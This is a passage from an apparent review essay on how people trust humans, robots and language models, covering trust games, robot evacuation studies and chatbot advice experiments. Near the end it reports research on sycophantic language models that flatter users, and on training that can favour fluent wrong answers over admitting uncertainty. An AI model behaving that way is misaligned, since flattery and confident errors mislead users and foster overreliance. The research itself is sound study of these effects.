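| Trustee gets the same either way | 66% (3 games) | 33% (4 games) |
| Trustee gains by betraying trust | 27% (11 games) | 7% (10 games) |

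People trusted more when the trustee had a reason to be honest, and when a lower chance of honesty was enough to make trusting worthwhile. Using these six averages as predictions gives an error of about 0.018, the same as the linear regression's error on the fitting games. The comparison favors the averages because they were calculated from the same games they predict, but it shows that the regression adds little to rough measures of belief and threshold.

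Trust was about four times as common in tempting games with a low threshold as in those with a high one (bottom row). This suggests that the trust index's role would still have been visible in the games with temptation alone, although Razin and Feigh argue that it would have been "completely obscured".

Trustors also seem to have noticed how much trustees stood to gain from betrayal. In one game with a break-even probability of 0.44, betrayal earned the trustee $7 instead of $6, and half of the trustors trusted. In another, with a break-even probability of 0.42, betrayal earned the trustee $7 instead of nothing, and only 18% trusted. Trustees honoured trust 25% of the time in the first game and 4% in the second, so trustors were too hopeful in both games, although they trusted more often in the game where trustees were more likely to honour trust.

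The ensemble also predicts some trust when the index is below one half, and Razin and Feigh call this trust coerced. They calculate that the trustee's control can override a trustor's lack of commitment if the control is about 2.7 times as strong. In the expected-payoff model, that ratio corresponds to a break-even probability of just under 0.7. Trustees who gained by honouring trust did so 97% of the time in the fitting games, so trusting them at that threshold was a good bet, and coercion is not needed to explain it.

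Students trusted more often than the equilibrium prediction in the games with temptation (17% against 0%) and less often in the games where honesty paid (65% against 100%). Across all 47 games, they trusted slightly less often than predicted. A model can therefore beat the equilibrium prediction here mostly by explaining caution, so its success is weak evidence that it explains overtrust.

Thresholds do not explain all of this caution. In one game, the trustor could keep $4 or risk it for $6 or nothing. In another, the trustor could keep $2 or risk it for $6 or a loss of $7. The break-even probabilities were similar, at 0.67 and 0.69, and almost every trustee honoured trust, gaining $5 by doing so in the first game and $8 in the second. Yet 93% of trustors trusted in the first game and 63% in the second, probably because successful trust raised the trustee's payoff from −$1 to $3 in the first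 game but cut it from $8 to $1 in the second. Trustors may have wanted to spare their partners, or feared that an angry partner would pay to punish them. Neither the trust index nor an expected-payoff model that counts only the trustor's money accounts for the wish to spare a partner.

The trustees' choices were far easier to predict. The equilibrium prediction had a test error of 0.0065 for them, and Razin and Feigh's best model reduced it to 0.0051. A trustee moves last, so they don't have to guess what their partner will do. Self-interest predicted trustees well but trustors poorly, as we would expect if much of the error for trustors comes from their uncertainty about their partners.

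### Human and machine trustees

For the second study, Razin and Feigh recruited 60 people online and gave each of them eight scenarios, four with a human trustee and four with a machine, for 480 decisions in total. The scenarios covered nine kinds of risk, from physical harm to loss of privacy. Participants decided, for example, whether to take a friend's route around traffic, join a drug trial, follow a GPS, use a dating app, or believe a military drone's identification of an enemy. Each scenario had a table of random payoffs that fitted its story. In 11 of the 34 scenarios, the story implied that refusing an untrustworthy trustee was worth more than refusing a trustworthy one. An algorithm played the trustees, mostly choosing the option with the highest payoff for them.

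Because each person saw different payoffs, the models had to predict individual decisions instead of shares. The first column of figures gives the percentage of decisions that a model got wrong after being fitted to all of them. The second comes from cross-validation, in which researchers repeatedly set aside part of the data, fit the model to the rest, and check its predictions on the part they set aside.

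| Model | Wrong, decisions already seen | Wrong, unseen decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Inequality aversion | 43.5% | 49.2% |
| Equilibrium prediction | 44.6% | 44.6% |
| Equity and reciprocity | 43.5% | 44.2% |
| Single decision tree | 11.7% | 41.9% |
| Charness–Rabin | 44.2% | 41.7% |
| Support vector machine | 7.9% | 38.7% |
| Nearest-neighbour ensemble | 0% | 37.9% |
| Binomial regression | 34.8% | 34.8% |

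Razin and Feigh emphasise that one classifier, the nearest-neighbour ensemble, reached 100% accuracy using the interdependence measures alone. A nearest-neighbour classifier predicts a decision from the most similar cases it has stored, so it can retrieve the answer if that decision is among them. The perfect score therefore shows that it could retrieve 480 stored decisions. On unseen decisions, it was wrong 38% of the time.

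The binomial regression predicted unseen decisions best, with an error rate of 34.8%, compared with 50% for random guessing. Its error rate was about 10 points lower than the equilibrium prediction's and 7 points lower than the Charness–Rabin model's, and the 7-point gap amounts to some 33 decisions out of 480. The lead is probably real but somewhat inflated, since Razin and Feigh tuned the regression to reduce this same error. The regression also combined the two approaches, because it kept both the equilibrium prediction and the interdependence measures after they removed the variables that didn't help.

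Inequality aversion predicted very well in the competition data but was now hardly better than guessing. The payoffs may be the reason, since they ranged from single digits to millions and included things like embarrassment and lost time. People can easily compare $8 with $2, but it is less clear what equality means between a driver and a car.

### Why BC came first

To find out which measures mattered, Razin and Feigh looked at the single decision tree, which sorts decisions by one measure at a time. It used the trustor's BC first, which is the part of the payoff that depends on matching trust to trustworthiness, then the trustee's payoff commitment, and then the trust index. These three measures were enough to classify 70% of the decisions used to train the tree. The trustor's FC mattered least on its own.

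Razin and Feigh take this to mean that people think first about what they could gain from cooperation. But the expected-payoff model leads to much the same ranking. Its formula for the gain from trusting is RC + (2p − 1) × BC. A larger BC makes trusting more attractive to anyone who thinks the trustee will probably be trustworthy, and the trustee's incentives help the trustor estimate p. FC doesn't appear in the formula.

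The trust index is the only measure in the tree that could favour the relational account, since it contains FC. Razin and Feigh argue that FC has its effect through the index. However, they removed RC before fitting the models because it overlapped too much with the other variables, so the index was the tree's main source of information about RC. The index is above one half exactly when RC is positive. The tree may have used the index only to tell whether RC was positive, in which case FC added nothing to its predictions.

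The tree is also a poor guide to what people were thinking. It mispredicted 41.9% of unseen decisions, slightly more than the Charness–Rabin model, which has no interdependence measures. With 480 decisions and many overlapping variables, a slightly different sample could easily produce a different first question.

### What participants saw

Razin and Feigh's models fitted decisions about humans and machines roughly equally well. The binomial regression was wrong about 31% of the decisions for both. The equilibrium prediction was wrong 39.6% of the time for human trustees but 48.9% for machines. Participants may have paid less attention to a machine's payoffs than to a person's, perhaps because they doubted that a GPS has interests. These figures all come from the decisions used to fit the models, so they don't show whether one model predicts both kinds of trust.

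Participants read only a few lines of text about each machine. They couldn't watch it work, see its mistakes or hear it speak, and they had to imagine what it looked like. Most said they relied more on the payoff table than on the story, and increasingly so as they went through the scenarios. If they mainly read the table, that would help explain why they treated humans and machines alike, because the tables looked the same for both. Some also found the table confusing, which may be one reason every model did worse than in the competition.

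Participants also had no time limit, and most spent two to four minutes on each scenario. Someone accepting a chatbot's answer may decide in a few seconds and never think about payoffs as numbers. The study shows how people use a payoff table when they have one, but overreliance usually happens without one.

### One theory for people and machines

Besides accuracy, Razin and Feigh argue that their approach is simpler, since two measures did better in their comparison than a long list of rules about fairness and kindness, and that the same measures apply to people and machines. Economists often explain trust by altruism, reciprocity or a dislike of inequality, but it is hard to explain why anyone would feel these towards a car. Explanations based on payoff commitment and control don't require such feelings. Drawing on work by Dunning and colleagues, Razin and Feigh acknowledge that if people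 trust strangers out of respect for their character, trust in humans and trust in machines may need separate theories.

Both arguments are reasonable replies to theories of fairness, but they don't count against the expected-payoff model, which is just as simple and general. It needs a belief and a threshold, and a person can have a belief about a car's reliability without attributing feelings to it. Neither study included this model. Razin and Feigh used the break-even formula in their theory but didn't enter the break-even probability as a predictor in either experiment. They also didn't fit a model in which the trustor expects the trustee to usually choose its highest-payoff action but occasionally make a mistake, even though their own algorithm behaved this way.

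Razin and Feigh also never asked participants how likely the trustee was to be trustworthy, so we can't tell whether someone who trusted a well-motivated trustee was responding to its commitment or expected it to behave well. Other researchers do ask about expectations. In *Guilt and Fairness*, Stringhi (2026) had people play a trust game with and without greater inequality in the players' starting amounts. Greater inequality cut trust from 34% to 14% and players' average expectation of what their partner would do from 0.30 to 0.20, while actual sharing fell from 44% to 20%. The fall in expectations could explain some of the fall in trust, though the two might also have a common cause.

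There seem to be no independent tests of the trust index against the break-even probability. The scenarios could be used for a first test, because the payoff from refusing varied with the trustee's behaviour. Comparing fewer models would also help. Healy and Park found that researchers are much better at identifying which model produced a set of choices when they compare only two models that make clearly different predictions.

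Someone with the data on the 480 decisions could test whether the relational account predicts anything that expected payoffs do not, by regressing the decisions on RC, BC, FC and the trustee's payoffs together. If people maximise expected payoffs, FC should have no effect of its own, like the credit in the previous section. If they follow the trust index, a larger FC should make them trust less when RC is positive and more when RC is negative. RC's overlap with the other measures would make the estimates less precise, and 60 people may be too few for a clear answer.

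## Does the account carry over from robots to language models?

The people in Razin and Feigh's study read scenarios about machines but never saw one work. Other researchers had already let people watch a robot make mistakes and then decide whether to follow it in a staged emergency. Nearly everyone followed it, which surprised the researchers because their framework, which borrowed from interdependence theory, predicted the opposite.

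### A framework based on risk

Roboticists used interdependence theory more than a decade before Razin and Feigh tested their formulas. Wagner and Arkin (2008), in *Analyzing social situations for human–robot interaction*, gave a robot an algorithm for analysing social situations and choosing how to behave. The theory was the "conceptual skeleton" of Alan Wagner's dissertation, *The role of trust and relationships in human-robot social interaction*. Wagner and Arkin (2011) used payoff tables to help a robot recognise situations that demand trust.

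Wagner, Robinette and Howard (2018), in *Modeling the Human-Robot Trust Phenomenon*, combined these ideas into one framework. They define trust as a belief that the trustee will act in a way that reduces the trustor's risk, when the trustor has put something at risk. The risk is the loss from misplaced trust multiplied by its probability. In the notation of the payoff table:

risk = (1 − p) × (A11 − A12)

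The trustor compares this risk with the most they are willing to take. For the contract, a wrong answer leaves the user 30 worse off than a right one, so an assistant that is right 75% of the time carries a risk of 0.25 × 30 = 7.5.

Wagner and colleagues attribute the limit on acceptable risk mainly to a person's history or personality. For someone who maximises expected payoff, the limit equals A11 minus the value of refusing. For the contract, that is 10 − 1 = 9, so the user accepts an assistant that is right 75% of the time and refuses one that is right 60% of the time, which has a risk of 12. With the evening deadline from the earlier example, refusing is worth −11, so the limit rises to 21 and the user accepts both. The break-even probability gives the same answers. The framework is therefore another form of the expected-payoff model if the limit changes with the value of refusing, but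 it misses the effect of the deadline if the limit is a fixed trait.

To test whether people recognise situations that demand trust, the researchers had 128 people read short stories in which Alice or Bob invested money, looked for a way out of a building or hired someone. Answers matched the framework 93% of the time when a story met its conditions for trust, but only 66% of the time when a story didn't. Wagner and colleagues single out the stories with pure fate control, where the trustor's choice made no difference and everything depended on the trustee. About a third of answers said these stories involved trust, although the framework says they don't.

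### Following a robot that has failed

In the framework, a robot's mistakes lower p, which raises the risk of following it again. In *Effect of Robot Performance on Human–Robot Trust in Time-Critical Situations*, Robinette, Howard and Wagner (2017) tested this in two online experiments, recruiting 106 and 129 people. Participants had to find the exit of a virtual maze twice, and before each attempt they chose whether to have a robot guide them. Some robots went straight to the exit in about 30 seconds. Others wandered for 90 seconds, or stopped in a corner with no exit in sight.

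In one version, participants earned a bonus of up to $1 for getting out of a maze quickly. In the other, the maze was a building in an emergency, and their character survived only if they got out in time. After a bad first round in the emergency version, the share of people who chose the robot again fell by about half, roughly in line with how many said they trusted it. In the bonus version, people also reported less trust, but their use of the robot fell by only 30%. Some said they no longer trusted the robot but thought it was better than no guide.

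Wagner and colleagues conclude that people assess different kinds of loss differently, but the payoffs alone may explain the result. The bonus shrank gradually with time, so a slow robot could still be worth something, but a robot that takes 90 seconds is useless to someone who has 30 seconds to live.

*Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios* (2016) describes an emergency that the researchers then staged in a real building. According to Georgia Tech Research Institute's *In Emergencies Would You Trust a Robot?* (2016), 42 volunteers, most of them college students, followed a robot labelled "Emergency Guide Robot" and controlled by a hidden researcher to a conference room. For some volunteers, the robot first went into the wrong room and circled twice. For several others, it stopped moving, and an experimenter said it had broken down. While the volunteers read an article behind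 a closed door, the researchers filled the hallway with artificial smoke, which set off the alarm. When the volunteers came out, the robot was pointing to an exit at the back of the building, away from the marked doorway they had come in through.

All 26 people in the main experiment followed the robot, although half had just seen it perform badly. Across the whole project, Wagner and colleagues counted 27 of 29 people who followed or stayed with a robot that had failed, and 13 of 13 who did so with one that hadn't. Paul Robinette gave R&D World (2016) nearly the same numbers, saying that 37 people followed the robot, two waited beside it, and three left through the marked exit.

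In most versions of the experiment, people lost nothing by following the robot, because it pointed to an exit. They overtrusted it only in the sense that its record didn't justify their trust. In one follow-up, the robot pointed into a dark room with no visible way out, and most people still didn't leave the way they had come. That is a more serious failure, but the follow-ups had at most 16 participants in total.

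The result contradicts both the framework and the findings from a simulated version of the same scenario, in which people trusted the robot much less after it took a roundabout route. Wagner and colleagues consider several explanations. Although most participants noticed that the robot got lost on the way to a meeting, they may not have thought this showed how it would perform in an evacuation. Stress may have made them passive. Many focused on the robot and never saw the exit sign, so they may not have realised that they had a choice. Georgia Tech Research Institute adds that the robot may have become an "authority figure".

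The simplest explanation is that participants didn't believe they were in danger. Several said they thought the smoke was part of the experiment, and *Using Virtual Reality to Simulate Human-Robot Emergency Evacuation Scenarios* (2022) concedes that a convincing emergency is hard to stage when people know they are in a study. But people also defer to robots when they don't know they are being studied. Wagner and colleagues describe an experiment in which a robot asked passers-by to let it into a locked university dormitory. Of the 15 people who thought it might be carrying a bomb, 13 let it in.

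Another experiment supports the idea that many people in the smoke saw no alternative. Nayyar and Wagner (2020), in *Effective Robot Evacuation Strategies in Emergencies*, put 480 people through a simulated evacuation with a 40-second limit. Some of them had earlier watched the robot go round an office in a figure of eight on the way to a meeting room. In half the conditions, a crowd ran the opposite way from the robot's directions. The table shows how many people followed a robot that led them in person:

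| | Robot made no mistakes earlier | Robot made mistakes earlier |
|---|---|---|
| No crowd | 75% | 60% |
| Crowd runs the other way | 45% | 12% |

The robot's mistakes reduced reliance on it by 15 points when people had nobody else to follow and by 33 points when they had an alternative. Razin and Feigh's formula for outside options and the expected-payoff model would both predict less reliance when there is a better alternative. But the crowd also gives people information, as Nayyar and Wagner point out. Seeing thirty people run the other way is a reason to think that the robot is wrong, which would lower p, so the experiment can't separate that effect from the effect of having a better alternative.

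### Who is the trustee?

A volunteer who assumed that a university would not let them come to harm was relying on the university at least as much as on the robot. With a language model, it is even less clear whom or what the user is relying on. Applying the theory requires identifying the trustee, because half of the payoffs in its table are the trustee's.

The payoffs could be those of the company that provides the model. Razin and Feigh did much the same for their autonomous car, using payoffs that represent its manufacturer, owners or insurers. Suppose a provider can save 1 per answer by using a cheaper model that is wrong 20 percentage points more often, and loses 10 in refunds and lost business whenever a user discovers an error. If users discover a share d of the errors, the extra errors cost the provider an average of 0.2 × 10 × d = 2d per answer. The provider therefore gains by using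 the cheaper model whenever users discover fewer than half of the errors. A company can be tempted in the ordinary sense, and users who never check answers increase the temptation.

But the company chooses its model in advance for all users, so it doesn't respond to any one user's trust. Only users as a group can influence that choice, for example by leaving. The trust game therefore describes the market for assistants better than it describes a user asking a single question.

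We could also assign payoffs to the model, but they would apply only during training. Developers adjust a model in training so that it gives answers people rate highly. If we count those ratings as its payoffs, a fluent wrong answer may score better than an honest "I don't know", which looks like temptation. Once the model is in use, it receives nothing when a user accepts its answer.

Yan, Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *Eliciting Trustworthiness Priors of Large Language Models via Economic Games*, are more willing to treat a model as a player. They compare asking a model for a literature review with sending money in a trust game, because the user risks citing papers that don't exist. Yan and colleagues suggest that researchers have mostly avoided such games because of the assumption that AI has no intentions, which they call increasingly outdated.

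One study tested 20 models. Each model saw five past exchanges from a trust game and predicted what share of the money a trustee would return next. The researchers used the prediction to generate new exchanges and repeated the process 30 times, until the predictions settled. People return 37% on average. GPT-4.1's predictions came closest to the human pattern, while GPT-5.2 and Grok-4.1-Fast predicted lower returns. However, the models were predicting what somebody else would do, and they had no money to lose. A model that predicts low returns could still be excellent at other tasks, such as reading contracts.

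The last option is to leave the trustee's payoffs blank. This keeps all the measures based on the user's own payoffs but removes the trustee's payoff commitment, which Razin and Feigh's best model of the competition data relied on. This option seems the most accurate for a single answer from a chatbot. It leaves the relational account with little that the expected-payoff model doesn't also have, unless users think of the chatbot as a partner with interests.

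### Without a body or a fire

Physical presence seems to give machines some of their authority. In an experiment that Wagner and colleagues cite, people threw books in the trash when a robot in the room told them to, but not when the robot gave the same instruction by video. A chatbot has no physical presence, and its user can usually stop to think, so neither presence nor stress can explain much overreliance on it. The failure to notice alternatives might carry over better, because someone who asks a chatbot about a contract already has an answer on the screen and may not think to check the contract in another window.

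A conversation also gives the user new ways to estimate p. They can ask the assistant how it found the notice period, and a good explanation may point to the right clause. But the explanation may also raise their confidence without adding evidence, because it comes from the same source as the answer. If the assistant remembers earlier contracts, its correct answers may be more useful, which raises A11, and the user loses more by switching to another assistant. The payoff table can represent both changes.

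The account fits open-ended advice less well. Someone in a smoky hallway either follows the robot or doesn't, and soon learns whether there is an exit, whereas a chatbot's user can accept half of an answer, rewrite it, or check only the part that worries them. *Propensity to trust in Large Language Models* makes a similar point about trust games, in which people can express trust only through a few numerical choices within a fixed payoff structure. The games below therefore measure what people expect from models more directly than how people use them.

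### Games against ChatGPT

*Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions* (Dvorak, Stumpf and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest experiment. Of its 3,552 participants, 2,905 played five two-player games for money, and 647 tried to tell human decisions from AI ones. In some cases, an early version of ChatGPT (30 January 2023) decided for one player, who still received the money. In most versions of the experiment, the other player stated what they would do if a human decided and what they would do if ChatGPT decided.

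In the trust game, each player had 5 units. The sender could keep everything or send 2 units, which the experimenters tripled, and the trustee could then return 0 to 6 units. The Prisoner's Dilemma used money instead of the two suspects' jail terms. In the Stag Hunt, cooperating pays best if the other player cooperates too.

| | Partner decides | ChatGPT decides for the partner |
|---|---|---|
| Sent money in the trust game | 74% | 62% |
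| Average amount returned by trustees | 2.55 | 2.35 |
| Cooperated in the Prisoner's Dilemma | 56% | 49% |
| Cooperated in the Stag Hunt | 76% | 70% |

Both columns have the same payoffs for both players, so RC, FC, BC, the trust index and the trustee's payoff commitment are also the same. Yet the share of people who sent money was 12 percentage points lower when ChatGPT decided. This is a serious problem for measures computed from a payoff table.

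The expected-payoff model can explain the difference if people thought ChatGPT was less likely to repay them. Participants rated AI as less trustworthy and cooperative than humans, though only slightly (2.08 against 2.25 on a scale from 0 to 4). They also said they cared less about equality when AI decided, even though a human would still receive the money. Beliefs about repayment may therefore account for only part of the difference. Asking people for both decisions side by side may also have encouraged them to choose differently in each.

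The players' caution was justified in the trust game, because ChatGPT returned little, but not in the Stag Hunt. ChatGPT always cooperated in the Stag Hunt, so players earned 8 if they cooperated and 5 if they didn't. The 30% who didn't cooperate can't have been exploiting ChatGPT's cooperation, because they earned less that way. They probably underestimated how likely it was to cooperate.

Dvorak and colleagues' set-up resembles Bohnet and Zeckhauser's lottery with a passive partner, in which people accepted worse odds than they did from a human who could betray them. If Dvorak and colleagues' participants saw ChatGPT as something like a lottery, they should have trusted it more than a human at the same odds. They trusted it less, but the study did not fix the odds or ask participants for the lowest chance of a good outcome they would accept. A low estimate of that chance, p, could therefore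 have hidden a weaker fear of betrayal.

When players didn't know whether a human or ChatGPT was deciding, they behaved as they did towards humans. Players also let ChatGPT decide for them whether to trust their partner, 51% of the time when the partner would know and 55% when the partner wouldn't. This saved them some effort, because players who made the decision themselves had to write a short justification.

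### Learning what to expect

Low expectations can change with experience. In *Miscalibrated trust hinders effective partner choices in human-AI collectives* (Jiang, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2025), 675 people played a trust game in small groups, some of which included GPT-4o bots. In each round, a selector could keep 10 points or give them to one of two candidates, who received triple the amount and chose how much to return. The selector could first send each candidate a question. The bots returned about 19 of the 30 points, while human candidates returned 11 or 12.

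When the researchers didn't reveal which candidates were bots, selectors chose bots and humans about equally often. Selectors could have told the two apart, since the bots' messages were more than twice as long as the humans', but on average they expected the bots to return only about 14 points. By the last round, they had also come to expect about 14 points from humans, who returned fewer than 10. Jiang and colleagues think that selectors credited humans with the bots' generosity.

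Labelling the bots made selectors avoid them at first. Humans received 59% of investments in the first two rounds but only 42% in the last five. By the end, selectors expected about 18 points from bots and 13 from humans, and they still underestimated the bots by nearly 2 points. This is roughly what the expected-payoff model would predict for people who start with a low opinion of bots and learn from results. However, selectors were in a good position to learn because they saw after every round what both candidates would have returned, feedback that someone who accepts an assistant's answer about a notice period doesn't get.

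Tan, Li and Wu (2025), in *Who is More Trustworthy, AI or Humans?*, found a less rational pattern. In their experiment, 148 people played 20 rounds with each of six trustees, some labelled human and some labelled AI. A program decided the returns, with a fixed chance of 25%, 50% or 75%, so the experiment tests the effect of the label, not of a language model's behaviour. People invested equally in both at first. Over time, they invested more often in the trustees labelled AI and were less likely to stop investing in them after a loss. After a successful investment, the label made no difference.

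Tan and colleagues fitted a learning model to the choices and found that people adjusted their expectations less after a loss when the trustee was labelled AI. Choices about AI were also more random. Randomness alone would make people invest more in bad trustees and less in good ones, but the researchers estimated that investment in AI would settle at a higher level whatever the chance of a return.

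If people feel less betrayed by a machine, a loss hurts less, so A12 is higher and they have less reason to stop. They might also treat the loss as a glitch that is unlikely to recur, which would keep p too high. Either would make a user slow to give up on an assistant that keeps making mistakes. In the maze experiments, however, one bad round was enough to make many people give up on the robot. But the robot had visibly failed at its only task, while people in the trust game knew only that they had lost some money.

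### Expecting a model to be clever

In *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games* (Barak and Costa-Gomes, 2025), 72 students played a guessing game in groups of three. Each player picks a number from 0 to 100, and the one closest to two thirds of the group's average wins £3. If everyone picks at random, the average is about 50, so a good guess is about 33. But if everyone sees that, 22 is better, and so on down to zero, the equilibrium prediction. A low number therefore suggests that a player expects the others to reason well.

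The students' average guess was 29 against other students and 23 against ChatGPT 3.5 and Claude 2. Three students (4.2%) picked zero against other students, and 11 (15.3%) did against the models. Six of the 11 said the models would be able to reason their way to zero, and four said they expected the models to cooperate and share the prize.

Both models picked 50. The students' mistake didn't make them lose, because any number below 50 beats two players who pick 50. The evidence for higher expectations is also somewhat weak. Everyone played against humans first and may have improved with practice. The difference in average guesses is also no longer significant when the one session that began with this version of the game is excluded. The word "cooperation" in the title is based on those four students.

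Still, the experiment suggests that some people expect models to reason better than their fellow students do, while Dvorak and colleagues' participants expected ChatGPT to be less kind than a human. Both groups judged models that are now several generations old.

### Less trust with money, too much with answers

The results of the money games seem to conflict with those of the advice experiments, in which people accept wrong answers far too easily. *GPT-3.5 altruistic advice is sensitive to reciprocal concerns* (2024) cites research in which people followed AI advice even when it encouraged them to break ethical rules. In Marcoccia and colleagues' study of film questions, people who could ask an AI gave more wrong answers and were much more confident in them.

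The findings conflict partly because researchers compare trust in a model with trust in a person in the money games, but compare people's answers with the correct ones in the advice experiments. Someone can trust a model less than a person and still trust it too much. In Dvorak and colleagues' study, 62% of participants were willing to send money to ChatGPT, which repaid so little that senders were worse off when it replaced a human.

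The expected-payoff model can explain most of what remains, because p is the chance that the language model will be generous in a money game, but the chance that it will be right in an advice task. A person can reasonably think the first is low and the second high, as they might for a brilliant but selfish colleague. The guessing game and the confidence ratings in the film study both fit this explanation.

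Refusing to rely on the AI also takes more effort in advice tasks than in trust games. Someone who keeps their money in a trust game has nothing more to do, while someone who rejects an assistant's answer has to find another one. Participants in Dvorak and colleagues' study had a similar reason to delegate their own decisions to ChatGPT, even though they hesitated to trust it as a partner.

In Razin and Feigh's terms, the important difference between money games and advice is temptation. A trustee in the money game visibly gains by keeping the money, so its payoff commitment is negative. A user who asks about a notice period sees no way for the assistant to profit from a wrong answer. The relational account therefore also implies more trust in advice than in money games. But in this explanation, temptation affects trust by changing the user's estimate of p, which doesn't explain why people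 treated ChatGPT differently from a human with identical payoffs.

The trust index doesn't help either, because it can be nearly the same for an advice task and a money game even when people have very different reasons to trust. Suppose a trustworthy partner in Dvorak and colleagues' game returns 3 of the 6 units and an untrustworthy one returns nothing. The sender ends up with 6 or 3, compared with 5 for keeping everything, so the index is 1/(1 + 2), or 0.33. The index for the contract, whose payoffs are invented, is 0.30.

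Researchers could test the expected-payoff explanation by having the same people decide whether to send money to a model and whether to accept its answers. They would match the payoffs across the two tasks and tell participants that the model repays money 60% of the time and answers correctly 60% of the time. If participants believed these figures but still accepted answers more readily than they sent money, neither payoffs nor beliefs about the odds could explain the difference. Betrayal aversion would be one possible reason, since keeping someone's money feels more like a betrayal than making a mistake does.

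Loyalty could also lead people to accept answers, but it had little chance to develop in these games. Dvorak and colleagues' participants got no feedback between rounds, Jiang and colleagues' selectors met new candidates each time, and 20 rounds with a labelled picture is brief compared with a year of daily conversations.

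## Do dependence and attachment lead people to accept a language model's errors?

Rusbult's investment model would predict that users become loyal to an assistant when they are satisfied with it, see no good alternative and have invested a lot in it, for example through a year of daily conversations. But Rusbult measured commitment as an intention to stay in a relationship, which doesn't require believing everything a partner says. Users can likewise be attached to an assistant, or determined to keep using it, and still check its answers. Overreliance means accepting wrong output, which researchers have measured much less often than attachment or the intention to continue using an assistant.

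### Commitment to a chatbot

The clearest cases of felt commitment come from Replika, a companion chatbot. Sex and Psychology describes a survey of 29 people, aged 16 to 72, who used Replika's "romantic relationship" setting. Many said their chatbots met their relational needs. PsyPost's *New study finds users are marrying and having virtual children* quotes a 66-year-old man from the same survey who called his chatbot his wife and felt he couldn't live happily without her. In *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (2024), users rated their relationship with Replika above one with a close friend for satisfaction, support and closeness, and only a close family member scored higher. These users also felt about as close to apps and brands as to colleagues and acquaintances, so they may not be typical. Both studies measured attachment among people who had chosen a chatbot for company.

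*Motivational determinants of continuance usage intention for generative AI* (2025) directly tests the investment model on a general-purpose assistant, using a survey of 446 ChatGPT users in the United States. Users who were more satisfied and had invested more felt more committed, and those who felt more committed were more likely to intend to keep using it. The outcome is continued use, so a user could score high on every question without ever accepting a wrong answer.

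Attachment can affect how people use an ordinary assistant only if it forms even when they know the assistant is a machine. In *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions*, Kleinert, Waldschütz and colleagues had 492 students exchange written answers to set questions with a partner. The partner's answers came either from another student or from PaLM 2, an older Google model, writing as invented students. When the questions were personal and the students believed their partner was human, they felt closer to the model's characters than to the real students (4.48 against 3.85 on a nine-point scale). This seems to be because the characters disclosed more about themselves. Telling students that their partner was an AI lowered closeness from 4.17 to 3.72, whether a student or the model had written the answers.

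The claim in the paper's full title that the AI did better "only when labelled as human" is stronger than the data support, because the test of whether the label changed the AI's advantage was not significant. Students who thought they were talking to an AI still became about one point closer to it during the conversation, so the label weakened attachment but did not prevent it. Kleinert and colleagues had also planned to measure trust with a trust game, but 47% of participants sent the maximum, which left too little variation to analyse. The experiment therefore shows how closeness forms but not whether it leads to reliance.

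### Warmth

Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), in *The Decision to Verify*, tested whether a friendly manner, an easy way to make users more satisfied, also makes them accept wrong answers. They gave 199 people six multiple-choice questions, such as which non-primates first recognised themselves in a mirror (the right answer was bottlenose dolphins and the wrong one was Asian elephants), along with answers from a chatbot based on GPT-4.1. Three of the chatbot's six answers were wrong. Some participants saw the answers in a neutral style, and others saw the same answers with emojis, an opening "Amazing question!" and a cheerful offer to explore the topic further. Everyone could search the web or ask another AI system, and a browser extension recorded the pages they opened.

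This experiment did measure acceptance of wrong output. Warmth roughly doubled the odds that people would choose the chatbot's wrong answer (p = 0.03). For an otherwise average participant, the chance rose from about a third to about a half. The estimate is imprecise, and the true effect could range from almost nothing to nearly a fourfold increase in the odds. Warmth had no significant effect in the other main analyses, including those of whether people checked an answer.

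Yazan and colleagues emphasise that warmth significantly increased agreement only when the chatbot was wrong. But the estimated effect was almost as large when it was right (0.66 against 0.72, in log odds) and narrowly missed significance, so warmth probably made people more likely to agree either way. When the chatbot was wrong, warmth didn't significantly reduce the share of right answers, perhaps because some of the people it swayed would otherwise have picked another wrong option. The looser measure described in the first section would count these people as overreliant, even though they would have answered wrongly anyway.

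The rival explanation is that friendly answers seem more accurate. If so, warmth raises p, and the expected-payoff model can explain the result. Yazan and colleagues provide some evidence against this. They compared people with the same general trust in chatbots and the same opinion of how hard the question was for the chatbot, and warmth still made a difference. However, they didn't ask participants how likely each answer was to be right. Participants also gave their ratings after choosing an answer, so the ratings may partly reflect the choice.

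People's beliefs about the chatbot seem to have mattered more than its manner. When people rated a question one standard deviation harder for the chatbot, their odds of accepting its wrong answer were about 85% lower. Here again, the rejection may have influenced the rating, since someone who has just rejected an answer has a reason to say the question was hard. People who trusted chatbots more were also more likely to accept wrong answers and much less likely to open ordinary websites.

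Many participants either always checked or never did. Of the 199, 82 opened ordinary websites for all six questions and 63 for none. One participant wrote, "I use chatgpt through my day, so I kind of blindly trust it". This sounds like a habit formed over a long relationship, as we would expect from the relational account. But someone who gets good answers all day also has grounds for a high p. The payoff model is also consistent with the all-or-nothing pattern. The reward was the same for every question, so a person who thinks checking is worth the effort for one will probably think so for the rest.

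### Flattery

A flattering reply has a pleasant tone and also tells users that they are right. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (*Science*, 2026), Cheng, Lee and colleagues compared 11 language models with people and found that the models endorsed users' actions 49% more often. They then ran three experiments in which a reply either took the participant's side in a conflict or said that the participant was in the wrong. The table shows how much the flattering reply changed participants' views, compared with the critical one.

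| | Imagined conflict, warm or neutral style | Imagined conflict, reply labelled human or AI | Participant's own conflict, live chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 804 | 801 | 800 |
| Belief in being right | +62% | +43% | +25% |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −28% | −21% | −10% |

In the first and third experiments, people who received flattery trusted the AI's competence 6 to 8% more and were 13% more willing to return to it with similar questions. The "dependence" in the paper's title is based largely on this willingness to return, which people reported after a single exchange. That is weak evidence about whether they would come to need the AI.

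The changes in judgment are closer to overreliance. Cheng and colleagues took the imagined conflicts from a Reddit forum whose members had ruled against the person in the participant's position, so a participant who came away convinced they were right had accepted a verdict that the forum rejected. Whether this was an error depends on how much we trust the forum's judgment. Participants' own conflicts had no such verdict, and the other person never gave their side. None of the experiments included a neutral reply, so criticism may account for part of the difference.

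Flattery could work through liking, or through p, since people trusted the flattering AI's competence more. In the experiment with labels, everyone read AI-written replies, but some participants thought a person had written theirs. They trusted this supposed person more and were more willing to return for advice, but the label made no significant difference to how right they felt or how willing they were to make amends. If people accept a verdict because they feel drawn to whoever gives it, the human label should have made the replies more influential.

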